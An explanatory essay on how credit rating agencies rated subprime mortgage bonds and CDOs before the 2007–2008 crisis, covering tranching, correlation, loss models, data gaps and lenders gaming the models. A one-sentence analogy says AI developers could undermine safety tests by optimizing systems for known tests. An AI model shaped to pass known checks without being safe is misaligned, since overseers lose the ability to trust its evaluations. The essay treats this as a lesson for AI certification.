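# Credit ratings of novel structured products before the 2007–2008 crisis

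## How credit ratings, mortgage bonds and CDOs worked before 2007

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Ratings run from AAA (Aaa at Moody's) down to default, and three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue almost all ratings. In the years before 2007, these firms gave their top rating to trillions of dollars of residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), which are bonds that pay investors out of a pool of home loans. They also gave it to collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pay investors out of a pool of other debts, at that time mostly lower-rated RMBS. Many of the underlying loans were new types with little default history. Mortgage defaults began to rise in 2006, and in 2007 and 2008 the agencies downgraded the bonds in large numbers.

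The episode raises the general question of how anyone can certify a new product whose failures are rare and happen at the same time. People who want third parties to certify AI systems as safe will also have to answer it.

Ratings of sound credits are hard to check because so few of them default. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, cite a Moody's figure that an average of 0.073% of bonds and borrowers with sound credit defaulted each year between 1983 and 2006. An agency that had rated 10,000 of them correctly would expect about seven defaults in a year. If defaults are independent, chance alone would produce eleven or more in roughly one year out of eight, so eleven defaults would be only weak evidence that the ratings were wrong. Ratings are even harder to check when defaults tend to happen together, because many years can pass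 with almost none, even if the ratings are badly wrong.

### What a rating promised

The agencies did not all measure the same thing. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary report by the commission's staff, explains that S&P and Fitch based their ratings on the probability of default. Moody's used expected loss:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the investment lost in a default

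If a bond has a 2% chance of default and a default would cost its holders half their money, its expected loss is 1%. Ashcraft and Schuermann note that Fitch also counted some expected recovery when rating structured products, which include RMBS and CDOs, so the distinction between rating the chance of default and rating expected loss was a little less clear for these products. Investors and regulators tended to treat the three agencies' scales as interchangeable anyway.

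Moody's tied each grade to a limit on expected loss. A bond qualified for Aaa if its expected loss over five years was below 0.0016%, or $16 on a $1 million bond. For Baa1 (BBB+ at S&P), near the bottom of the "investment grade" range that runs from AAA to BBB−, the limit was 0.605%, or $6,050. The second limit is nearly 380 times the first, but both are small, and it takes a great deal of data to tell such small expected losses apart. In Fitch's default history for corporate bonds, all ten investment-grade steps fit between annual default rates of 0.02% and 0.75% (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009, *The Economics of Structured Finance*).

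The agencies had decades of defaults to study for corporate bonds, but not for the new products. They still told investors that ratings meant the same thing on both. S&P wrote in 2007 that an AAA securitized bond should show the same credit quality as an AAA corporate bond. This was probably the most valuable part of the agencies' promise, because a buyer who knew nothing about mortgages could rely on what AAA had meant elsewhere.

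In court, the agencies argued that their ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment, and judges mostly agreed. In 1999, one judge ruled that an investor's reliance on a rating was "not reasonable", although regulators were relying on the same ratings. The Senate's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, reproduces a disclaimer in which S&P told users not to rely on its ratings when making any investment decision.

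### Who paid for ratings, and who needed them

John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, for railroad bonds, and for decades investors paid the agencies through subscriptions. The major agencies then switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a security chooses and pays the agency that rates it. White (2009), in testimony to the Senate, dated the switch to the early 1970s, while Ashcraft and Schuermann dated it to 1970 for Moody's and Fitch and a few years later for S&P.

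Having issuers pay for ratings created an obvious conflict of interest. The earlier arrangement, in which investors paid, was also flawed because investors can often learn a rating from others who have paid for it. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, modeled both arrangements and found that having investors pay is efficient only if it can overcome this free-riding.

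The agencies earned high fees from structured products. S&P charged up to 12 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of a structured deal's face value, compared with at most 4.25 for an ordinary bond. At 12 basis points, the fee on an $880 million mortgage deal would be about $1 million.

Sellers were willing to pay for ratings because regulators had made high ratings valuable. In 1931 the federal bank regulator let banks carry publicly traded bonds at full book value only if they were rated BBB or better. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied broker-dealers' capital requirements to ratings. It accepted ratings only from agencies it recognized, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch, because it feared that broker-dealers' demand for high ratings would inflate them. Other rules restricted what investors could buy. Money market funds could hold only securities with one of the top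 two short-term ratings or comparable unrated securities, and from 1989 pension funds could buy asset-backed bonds if they were rated A or higher.

The rule that affected mortgage bonds most directly came in 2001, when US regulators began setting banks' capital requirements for RMBS by rating. Capital is the owners' money that a bank must hold to absorb losses. A BBB bond required five times as much capital as an AAA or AA bond, and a BB bond ten times as much. The Senate investigators concluded that such legal requirements increased demand for good ratings and put pressure on the agencies to issue them.

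Foreign investors also bought AAA mortgage securities because they wanted debt that was almost as safe as US Treasury bonds but paid slightly more, according to *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. Few of these buyers could check the ratings themselves. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, observed that investors generally could not get loan-by-loan data on subprime RMBS, bonds backed by mortgages to people with poor credit histories. Many also lacked the statistical training to use such data.

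### One dollar through an RMBS

To make an RMBS, an investment bank gathered a few thousand home loans, placed them in a trust and had the trust issue bonds in layers, or tranches, which bore losses in a fixed order from the bottom up. In a typical split given by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff, each dollar of loans backed 80 cents of AAA bonds, 15 cents of AA or A bonds, 3 cents of BBB bonds, and 2 cents of BB bonds and an unrated "equity" layer. A tranche's credit support is the amount of losses, as a share of the pool, that the junior layers absorb before that tranche loses anything.

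Ashcraft and Schuermann analyze GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, which held $881.5 million of subprime loans made by the lender New Century. Its AAA tranches made up 79.35% of the pool and had credit support of 20.65%. One of the BBB tranches made up only 1.25% of the pool and had credit support of 3.90%. Its holders would start to lose money once losses passed 3.90% of the pool, and would lose everything at 5.15%. Because a small rise in losses can wipe out a tranche this thin, such tranches tend to lose either all of their value or none of it.

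The monthly reports show where borrowers' money went. Of each dollar that the trust received in July 2006:

- about 60 cents was repaid principal, all of which went to holders of the AAA tranches;
- 23 cents paid interest on the bonds;
- just over 2 cents paid the companies that collected the mortgage payments;
- a little under 1 cent covered an interest-rate hedge and prepayment penalties, which belonged to a separate class of holder;
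- nearly 14 cents was left over.

The remaining interest is called excess spread. It existed because the borrowers paid about 8.3% interest while the bonds cost the trust about 5.6%. Excess spread absorbed losses before any tranche did, and whatever was left went to the owners of the bottom layer. Dealers estimated that with this cushion an average BBB− tranche would not lose money until losses reached 9% of the pool, twice what the layers beneath it could absorb alone.

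The agencies had to decide how much credit support each grade required. Under a probability-of-default standard, the analyst estimated how likely each level of pool loss was, then found the level that losses would exceed only as often as the grade permitted. Moody's took each possible loss above the tranche's credit support, multiplied the excess by its probability and added up the results. Under both methods, the AAA grade depended on the estimated probability of very large losses that the agency had seldom or never observed.

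Mortgage bonds had a reputation for safety by then, which the Senate report attributes to years in which borrowers with 30-year, fixed-rate mortgages seldom defaulted. That record came largely from a different kind of loan than most of those in the New Century pool, where 30-year, fixed-rate mortgages made up 9% of the balance. About 88% consisted of loans whose rate was fixed for two or three years and then floated. A typical borrower's payment on these loans would rise by at least 25% within about three years, even if market interest rates did not change.

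### The BBB layer becomes a CDO

AAA tranches sold easily, but buyers for the lower-rated ones could be hard to find. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, CDOs created new demand for these lower tranches. An arranger bought BBB tranches from many RMBS, pooled them and issued new tranches backed by the pool. In the typical CDO described by the Commission's staff, 76% of the new bonds were AAA, 14% were AA or A, 6% were BBB and 4% were equity.

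For each original dollar of mortgages, the 3 cents of BBB bonds therefore became almost 2.3 cents of AAA bonds, raising the AAA total from 80 cents to a little over 82. The increase was small, but CDOs provided buyers for the layer that was hardest to sell, and without such buyers the rest of the deal was harder to do. CDOs also lowered capital requirements, because under the 2001 rule an AAA bond needed a fifth of the capital of a BBB bond, even if it came from a CDO whose AAA layer consisted entirely of claims on BBB bonds.

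### Why pooling helps only sometimes

Repackaging shifts losses from senior bondholders to junior ones without making any borrower more likely to pay. How much safer this makes the senior bonds depends on default correlation, the degree to which defaults happen together.

Coval and colleagues use two bonds to show that the safety of a senior tranche depends on how likely the bonds are to default together. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10% chance of default. An issuer pools them and issues two $1 tranches. The junior tranche defaults if either bond does, and the senior tranche defaults only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the senior tranche is one-tenth as likely to default as either bond. If the bonds always default together, that chance is 10%, and the senior tranche is no safer than either bond.

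For cases in between, write *p* for each bond's chance of default and *ρ* for the default correlation. Their definition of correlation then gives

probability that both default = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

and the tranches come out as follows.

| Default correlation | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

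Each row adds up to 20%, the combined risk of the two original bonds. Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the senior tranche's risk. An agency could therefore estimate each bond's default risk perfectly and still misgrade the senior tranche by a wide margin if it misjudged the correlation.

Larger pools make the method more effective, as long as defaults are unrelated. With three such bonds, the senior tranche fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two-thirds of the money is in tranches safer than the bonds themselves. The method also works on junior tranches. Pooling two junior tranches from separate two-bond pools, each with a 19% chance of failing, and dividing them again creates a senior tranche that fails only 3.6% of the time.

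This last step is roughly what a CDO did with BBB mortgage bonds, where the assumption of unrelated defaults was weakest. In a pool of some 4,000 mortgages, individual borrowers' job losses and divorces already average out. But something that hits a large share of borrowers at once, such as a fall in house prices, can still push the pool's losses up into the BBB layer. A national fall would also hit the other pools in the same CDO.

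### The size of the market

Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs. By value, 90% of the RMBS and 84% of the CDOs were rated Aaa. These shares are higher than in the typical deals above, probably because the totals include safer collateral. For one sample pool of loans to borrowers with strong credit, Moody's model required Aaa credit support of only about 3%.

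Riskier loans supplied much of the growth. Ashcraft and Schuermann report that annual issuance of subprime RMBS rose from $87 billion in 2001 to $449 billion in 2006. Issuance backed by Alt-A loans rose from $11 billion to $366 billion over the same years. These loans went to people with good credit on looser terms, often without proof of income. Coval and colleagues note that about 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, the top grade, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products, more than it earned from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds.

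### Timeline, 1996 to 2008

The downgrade dates come from *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, and most of the other dates come from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff.

- 1996: Moody's publishes the framework that it will use for subprime RMBS for the next ten years.
- 2001: US regulators tie bank capital for RMBS to ratings.
- 2003: Moody's adopts a new simulation model for large prime loans and Alt-A loans, but not for subprime.
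- 2005: Subprime RMBS issuance peaks at $465 billion.
- 2006: Mortgage defaults begin to rise sharply. In September Congress gives the SEC oversight of rating agencies but bars it from regulating their methods. Late in the year Moody's starts to phase in a subprime version of its newer model.
- July 2007: Moody's and S&P downgrade hundreds of subprime RMBS within a few days.
- October 2007: Moody's downgrades CDOs.
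- January 2008: In one day S&P downgrades, or warns that it may downgrade, more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs.

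## Estimating losses on mortgages with little default history

To rate a subprime RMBS, an agency first had to estimate how much the loans in its pool would lose. Raiter (2010), who spent ten years at S&P and headed its residential mortgage group, described this work to the Senate in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*. The lender or investment bank that wanted the rating sent S&P a computer file with a line for every loan. By 2003 a typical file covered about a thousand loans, and some covered ten thousand or more, with at least 85 pieces of information on each loan.

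S&P's model, LEVELS, flagged loans whose data did not meet its criteria, estimated how each of the others would perform and added up the results. It then calculated the credit support required for each grade from AAA down to B. A committee confirmed that the analyst had followed every step but did not vote on the result. Moody's put the result to a committee vote, and the committee could depart from the model's output.

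Neither agency checked the file against borrowers' documents. Raiter recalls that S&P discouraged its analysts from even using the term "due diligence" because it feared legal liability. Raymond McDaniel, Moody's chairman, and Yuri Yoshizawa, one of its senior managers, told the Senate that Moody's analysts received anonymous data and never saw individual loan files (*Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel and Yuri Yoshizawa*, 2010). A false income or an inflated appraisal therefore went straight into the loss estimate. Both agencies relied on the sellers' promises to buy back any loan that they had misdescribed. Such a promise is worth little if the seller fails, and Lehman Brothers, which had made such promises, went bankrupt in September 2008.

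The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff reconstructed how Moody's rated subprime pools from about 1996 to the end of 2006. Moody's estimated each pool's expected loss, the average share of the original balance that it would lose over its life, from past relationships between losses and loan characteristics. These included the borrower's credit score, debts relative to income, proof of income and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home (the loan-to-value ratio). In one sample pool, raising the average loan-to-value ratio by ten percentage points increased the expected loss from 2.96% to 4.76%.

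Moody's then multiplied the estimate by a factor for the originator, the company that had made the loans. The factor was below one for originators it considered good and above one for those it considered poor. In written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), Moody's described two lenders with identical practices, one of which works with brokers who bring in more fraudulent applications. The difference might not be visible in the loan files, but over time that lender's loans would perform worse, and Moody's would require more credit support for its pools. Because the adjustment depended on past results, it would have been slow to change when a lender loosened its standards.

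Finally, Moody's chose a standard deviation, a measure of how far actual losses might differ from the estimated mean. It used a smaller one for pools with more loans or a wider geographic spread. The mean and standard deviation defined a curve showing the probability of each level of loss on the pool.

### From pool losses to the AAA tranche

Moody's used a lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of the loss follows the familiar bell shape. Losses on this curve are never negative, and a long tail to the right represents rare, very large ones. If *m* is the mean loss and *s* the standard deviation, the curve has two parameters:

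*σ*² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²)

*μ* = ln *m* − *σ*²/2

The chance that losses exceed a tranche's credit support *c* is then

P(loss > *c*) = 1 − Φ((ln *c* − *μ*)/*σ*)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value.

If an agency estimates that a pool has a mean loss of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.5%, then *σ* is about 0.47 and *μ* about −3.11. The chance that losses reach an AAA tranche with credit support of 20% is then about 0.08%, or one in 1,300. (The example leaves out excess spread, which would give the tranche some extra protection.) If the true mean and standard deviation are twice the estimates, at 10% and 5%, the chance is about 4.4%, or one in 23, which is nearly sixty times the agency's figure.

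Changing the two figures separately shows where most of the danger lies.

| Mean pool loss | Standard deviation | Chance that losses exceed 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| 5% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.4% |

Doubling the mean alone roughly doubles the risk to the AAA tranche, while doubling the standard deviation alone multiplies it by about 25. An agency could therefore predict average losses well and still badly misjudge its AAA ratings.

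The standard deviation is also harder to estimate. Suppose that 4,000 equal loans each have an independent 10% chance of default, and that each default costs half the loan. The mean loss is 5%, but the standard deviation is only about 0.24%, because independent defaults average out over so many loans. Almost all of a 2.5% standard deviation must therefore come from factors that affect many borrowers at once, above all house prices. To estimate it well, an agency needed to know how often house prices fall nationwide and what happens to borrowers when they do.

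Correcting the error would have reduced the share of the loans the seller could turn into AAA bonds from 80% to 60%. Doubling both the mean and the standard deviation of losses doubles the loss at every percentile, so the AAA tranche would have needed 40% credit support, instead of 20%, to be as safe as before.

The error is even larger in expected loss, the measure Moody's uses. If the AAA tranche makes up the top 80% of the pool, its expected loss rises from about 0.003% to 0.26%, more than ninetyfold. Under Moody's five-year limits, this lowers the rating from just below Aaa to the border between A2 and A3.

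### The data behind the models

S&P had no records of how individual loans had performed when Raiter joined in 1995, although he had assumed that the rating agencies had enormous amounts of data. Its model scored each loan according to a set of rules. To build a statistical replacement, S&P had to request data from the companies whose bonds it rated, and the 1996 version of LEVELS drew on about 250,000 loans. A version that S&P introduced in late 2002 or early 2003 drew on about 650,000.

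Around the same time, S&P collected data on some 2.8 million loans for the next version of LEVELS. By early 2004, Raiter says, the first results from this larger data set indicated that LEVELS was understating the risk of some subprime and Alt-A loans. The mortgage group asked for money to develop the new version in its 2003, 2004 and 2005 budget submissions, and management refused each time without giving a reason. S&P did not adjust the existing model until March 2005, and it did not use the changes to re-rate older bonds. To Raiter's knowledge, it never put the 2.8-million-loan version into use. S&P Global now advertises a version of LEVELS calibrated on nearly eight million loans.

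Moody's was slower to change its subprime method. In 1996 it relied on data from the mortgage bankers' trade association, the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, private mortgage insurers and its own records of rated pools. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) reports that analysts who later studied subprime loans had almost no data from before 1998. The basic framework Moody's used for subprime until late 2006 was therefore older than nearly all the subprime loans in analysts' databases.

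In April 2003, Moody's released a newer model, Moody's Mortgage Metrics (M3), for large prime loans and Alt-A loans. Its developers used data on more than 500,000 mortgages. M3 ran each loan in a pool through 1,250 simulated economic scenarios with different interest rates, unemployment and house prices in each state. Loans in the same state faced the same house prices, and all the states were part of the same national economy, so defaults in the model could rise together. Moody's told the Commission that it rebuilt the model with new loan data about every five years, and it began work on the next version only in the third quarter of 2008.

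House prices in the M3 scenarios rose by about 4% a year on average. A borrower who starts by owing 90% of a home's value would owe about 80% after three years of such growth, even without repaying any principal. If prices fell by 5% a year instead, the same borrower would owe 105%. Borrowers who lose a job or get divorced can usually sell or refinance if the home is worth more than the debt, but they are much more likely to default if it is worth less.

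Even millions of loans do little to fill this gap if they all come from the same few years of rising prices, though they can show which borrowers are riskier than others. An analyst at one investment bank wrote in June 2005 that the bank would not project losses for price falls steeper than 2.5%, because its data contained "no meaningful home price declines".

### Fitting a model to the analysts' expectations

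Moody's had the same problem when it built M3 Subprime, which it released in late 2006. Roger Stein, who led the work, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission how his team dealt with it (*Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein*, 2010). When the team estimated the model from historical data, it produced losses that Moody's mortgage analysts thought were too low, even on average. The team therefore changed the model's parameters until its losses on a set of representative pools matched what the analysts expected.

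One of the main changes was to prepayment rates. Borrowers prepay when they pay off a mortgage early, usually by selling or refinancing, and the loan can then no longer default. In the historical data, subprime borrowers prepaid quickly because rising house prices let them refinance. Stein's team lowered the prepayment rates and made them respond less to price increases. Moody's also told the Commission that it had added an effect of falling home equity that was absent from the data.

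For the Aaa level, Moody's then multiplied the pool's loss in the worst of the 1,250 scenarios by more than two. The result was the starting point for the credit support required. One scenario in 1,250 is a probability of 0.08%, so the Aaa standard depended on events more extreme than any in the simulation. The team set the multiplier by asking what analysts and committees felt comfortable with. Stein acknowledged that the historical data "provided no guidance in this regard".

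The interviewer asked why Moody's needed a model if its analysts' opinions determined the answer. Stein replied that the data still gave good information about how prepayment, default and losses were related, even if they made the overall level of losses look too low. The model also ranked pools consistently and let outsiders see what drove a rating. These are fair reasons to use the model to compare pools. But an AAA rating was also a claim about the absolute level of risk, and the model's estimate of that level was only the analysts' own judgment in numerical form.

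That judgment did not allow for a housing collapse. Nicolas Weill, Moody's chief credit officer for structured finance, recalled forecasts at the time that national house prices would fall by perhaps 10%, or 15% at worst. In October 2006 Moody's own economic research company forecast a fall of just under 5%. Moody's also did not track how many subprime mortgages lenders were making, and its models did not explicitly depend on the size of the market, although it says its analysts considered growth when they set loss expectations. If easy lending was holding up house prices and letting weak borrowers refinance, tighter lending could lower prices and prevent refinancing at the same time.

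### Whether better modeling would have been enough

Gerardi and colleagues split the rise in foreclosures into two parts: how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices, and how far prices moved. In their notation, with *f* for foreclosures, *p* for prices and *t* for time,

d*f*/d*t* = d*f*/d*p* × d*p*/d*t*

An analyst could go wrong by underestimating the response, d*f*/d*p*, or by failing to expect the fall in prices, d*p*/d*t*. The paper concludes that most of the market made the second mistake.

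They tested this by estimating models on data through 2004, as an analyst could have done in early 2005, and then feeding in the house prices that followed. One set of Massachusetts records tracked each homeowner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. Using the records from 2000 to 2004, the model accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among subprime buyers from 2004, and 63% among those from 2005. House prices almost never fell in the 2000–2004 data, yet the model still predicted a large increase in foreclosures once prices fell.

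The model could project foreclosures among homeowners with negative equity only because the authors had chosen a curved relationship between equity and foreclosure. When they used data from 1990 to 2004, which did include a fall in Massachusetts prices, the model accounted for only a third of the foreclosures among the 2005 buyers. They attribute the difference mainly to how much extra risk the model estimated for subprime borrowers from each sample. They also concede that an analyst who wanted a reassuring answer could have found a specification that gave one.

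Estimates also depended on whether the data tracked loans or homeowners. If a homeowner refinances twice and then defaults, a database of loans shows two repaid loans and one default, while a database of homeowners shows one default. The industry's standard data tracked loans, and models built on them predicted a smaller increase in foreclosures than models built on homeowner data. The Massachusetts records, which tracked homeowners, were available in principle, but the industry appears to have made little use of them.

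Looser lending standards explain at most part of the errors. The average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans from 2004, so a shift toward riskier types cannot account for the whole increase in defaults. Part of the rest could reflect a decline in loan quality that the data did not capture. According to the paper, no research had yet been able to separate the effect of such a decline from flaws in the paper's model of how borrowers respond to prices.

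Investment banks' research from 2005 and 2006 suggests that many analysts understood the danger. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reproduces a Lehman Brothers forecast from August 2005 for a pool of new subprime loans.

| Scenario | House prices | Lehman's probability | Pool loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% | 1% to 6% |
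| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year | 15% | 1% to 6% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 1% to 6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario. By 2012, analysts expected losses of about 22% on comparable deals. Lehman's analysts had estimated the effect of a fall in prices fairly accurately, but they gave the meltdown scenario a probability of only 5%.

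S&P considered a severe fall in house prices but underestimated the losses it would cause. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which prices fell over two years by 30% for half of a pool and by 10% for the other half. This fall was steeper than the one in Lehman's meltdown scenario, but S&P predicted losses of only 5.8% and no defaults or downgrades among investment-grade tranches. Analysts at another investment bank ran the same scenario, got losses more than twice as high and wrote that S&P's figures "greatly understate the risk". In May 2006 S&P added a mild recession to its scenario and still expected no downgrades of A-rated bonds and few of BBB bonds. Gerardi and colleagues treat S&P as the exception to their argument and conclude that it greatly underestimated how strongly borrowers would respond to falling prices.

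This supports part of Raiter's account. S&P misjudged how sensitive losses were to falling house prices, other analysts told it so in 2005, and it had an unfinished model that already estimated higher risk. Raiter believes that using the new version by early 2005 would have made the riskiest loans unprofitable to securitize. That is harder to accept because his statement gives no figure for the size of the underestimate. The 2.8 million loans also came from years when house prices were mostly rising. The larger data set could probably have corrected estimates of average losses on new types of loans, and so the credit support for the lower tranches, but it would have revealed much less about the effects of a national fall in prices. Stein doubted that data could settle the matter at all, because experiments at Moody's that included the crisis years still did not produce large enough extreme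 losses from history alone.

Moody's defends itself mainly by pointing to the fall in home prices, which McDaniel and Yoshizawa call the most important cause of the losses. They say that Moody's had steadily raised the credit support it required for subprime bonds from 2003 to 2006. By 2006, more than half the loans in a pool would have had to default, with only half the value of the homes recovered, before an Aaa bond lost money. They blame an "unprecedented confluence" of falling prices, tighter credit and fraud. But falling prices and tighter credit were connected, because lenders are less willing to refinance a borrower whose home has lost value.

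Calling a price fall unlikely doesn't justify the lower ratings either. Lehman's meltdown scenario, with losses of 17.1%, would have wiped out a typical BBB− tranche, which was thin and began to lose money once losses reached about 9%. A 5% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of at least 5%, about three times Moody's five-year limit of 1.68% for Baa3, its equivalent of BBB−. If the pessimistic scenario also wiped out the tranche, the expected loss would be 20%. Lehman's probabilities were rough, but an agency that accepted them had no grounds for rating such a tranche investment grade. These were the tranches that went into CDOs.

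## How lenders and banks fitted loans to the rating models

The agencies' models assumed that a new loan would perform like an old loan with the same recorded traits. That assumption can fail once lenders know which traits the models use. Two applicants may have the same credit score and want to borrow the same share of a home's value, but one may be about to lose a job. A loan officer who interviews both might find this out. If the lender plans to sell the loan and the buyer sees only the recorded traits, the lender gains little by asking.

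*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) divides what a lender can learn about a borrower into hard information, which an outsider can verify, and soft information, which an outsider can't. In the paper's theoretical model, hard information is free, but soft information takes a loan officer's time to collect. A lender that keeps its loans collects soft information on borderline applicants, because turning away the bad ones saves it money. Investors pay the same price for all loans with the same hard information and interest rate, so a lender that expects to sell nearly all its loans stops collecting soft information and lends to people it would once have rejected.

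Investors in this theoretical model understand the change and pay less for the loans. But people who fit a statistical model to older loans make errors when they apply it to new ones. This is an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships estimated from past behavior no longer hold when people's incentives change. AI developers could cause the same problem by optimizing their systems for known safety tests.

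### Testing an old model on new loans

Subprime lenders securitized about 30% of their loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. To see how this increase affected default predictions, Rajan and his coauthors built a default model similar in approach to S&P's LEVELS. They fitted it to about 268,000 subprime home-purchase loans made between 1997 and 2000, using credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then predicted how many of the loans made in each later year would default within two years.

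| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model predicted fewer than a quarter of the defaults on 2006 loans. It rated those loans as safer than the 2001 loans, in part because the average credit score had risen from 611 to 636. Some other recorded traits had worsened, with the average loan-to-value ratio rising from about 85% to 87% and the share of loans with little or no documentation rising from 26% to 44%.

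Several other results fit the idea that lenders had stopped collecting soft information. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in borrowers' interest rates, so lenders must have been setting rates largely on other grounds. By 2006, those two numbers explained 50%. Prediction errors were also largest for loans with low documentation, where soft information should matter most. The model, refitted each year with separate versions for low- and full-documentation loans, underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20.1 points for low documentation and 9.8 points for full documentation. For 2001 loans, the two errors were almost the same. In a check on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off, the errors were only about one point.

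House prices explain much of the 2006 shortfall. Refitting the model on all loans made through 2005 reduced the shortfall from 25.5 points to 15.1. Adding the change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known, reduced it to 6.1. Weaker screening may account for more than the remaining 6.1 points, because the refitted model was already fitted partly to poorly screened loans. The loans from 2001 to 2004 are better evidence of weaker screening, because the original model still underpredicted their defaults by four to eight points even though national house prices did not fall in the two years after lenders made them.

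Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitization is the main reason default models break down. They used millions of records on loans made between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders kept. Models fitted to one period were often very inaccurate in another, even after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. Machine-learning models failed too. They think this happens because the link between borrowers' recorded traits and what later happens to them, such as a fall in their home's value, changes with the economy.

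The two explanations imply different errors. If the economy is the cause, a model fitted in bad years should predict too many defaults in good ones. If lenders are exploiting gaps in the model, it should keep predicting too few. The errors grew steadily from 2001 to 2004, while house prices were rising, which looks more like the result of lenders exploiting the model, though both causes probably contributed by 2006.

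The agencies do not seem to have allowed for either. Rajan and his coauthors looked at pools from 2005 and 2006 in which at least 30% of the loans had low documentation. The pools where their model most underestimated defaults had little or no extra credit support for the AAA tranches. In November 2007, S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60%.

### The dispute over the 620 cutoff

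Benjamin Keys and three coauthors looked for more direct evidence that selling loans weakened screening. Lenders found it easier to sell low-documentation loans if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are nearly identical, and those at 621 should be very slightly safer, but loans just above the cutoff defaulted roughly 10% to 25% more often than loans just below it. Keys and his coauthors concluded that lenders had screened loans less carefully when they expected to sell them.

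Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman accepted that defaults jumped at a credit score of 620 but disputed the cause. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised lenders to look more closely at applicants below that score. A lender that followed this advice would screen those applicants more closely whether or not it meant to sell the loan. Bubb and Kaufman found jumps in defaults even in groups of loans where the chance of a sale did not change at 620, which is hard to explain if easier sales caused the jump.

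Keys, Seru and Vig later found that borrowers just above the 620 cutoff were worse on traits that banks left out of the data for investors, such as self-employment. Griffin's review of research on mortgage fraud, *Ten Years of Evidence* (2020), cites this to support the view that securitization weakened screening. But both sides already agreed that lenders screened less above 620. They disagree about why, and the jump at 620 cannot show how much securitization loosened screening overall.

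In either case, lenders had checked borrowers with credit scores just above 620 less carefully than those just below. A rating agency's model would therefore underestimate these higher-scoring borrowers' chance of default if it assumed that risk falls smoothly as the score rises.

### Choosing loans to suit the model

Investment banks could also improve a pool's rating by choosing which loans to include. S&P licensed LEVELS to its customers, so a bank could run a pool through the model before submitting it. In a statement for the Senate's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* hearing, Raiter said that several weeks before a deal closed, S&P told the bank how much credit support each grade required. The bank could then replace loans that S&P's checks had flagged.

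If a bank runs several pools through a rating model and submits the one with the best result, that pool will tend to be overrated, even if every loan file is accurate. Suppose a bank can assemble ten different pools that are equally risky. The model estimates how much credit support each one needs, with a random error that has a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the bank submits the pool with the lowest estimate, that pool will have about 1.5 points too little credit support on average. The model will therefore underestimate the support needed for the pools banks submit, even if its estimates are right on average for pools chosen at random.

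Banks could also mix high and low credit scores. If 10% of borrowers with a score of 660 default, a pool made up entirely of such borrowers has a default rate of 10%. Now suppose that half of a pool's borrowers have a score of 580 and default 25% of the time, while the other half have a score of 740 and default 3% of the time. The average score is still 660, but the default rate is

(25% + 3%) / 2 = 14%

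Defaults are 40% higher in a pool split evenly between borrowers with credit scores of 580 and 740 than in a pool where every borrower scores 660, because moving from 660 to 580 adds far more risk than moving from 660 to 740 removes. An analyst or investor who looks only at the average score would see no difference between the pools.

LEVELS calculated a default probability for each loan, so mixing scores should not have distorted its predictions as long as its estimates for the weakest borrowers were right. If it had put the 580 borrowers' default rate at 15% instead of 25%, it would have predicted a 9% default rate for the mixed pool, lower than for the uniform one. Rajan and his coauthors found errors of this kind in their model, which underestimated defaults most for borrowers with low scores.

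### False information in loan files

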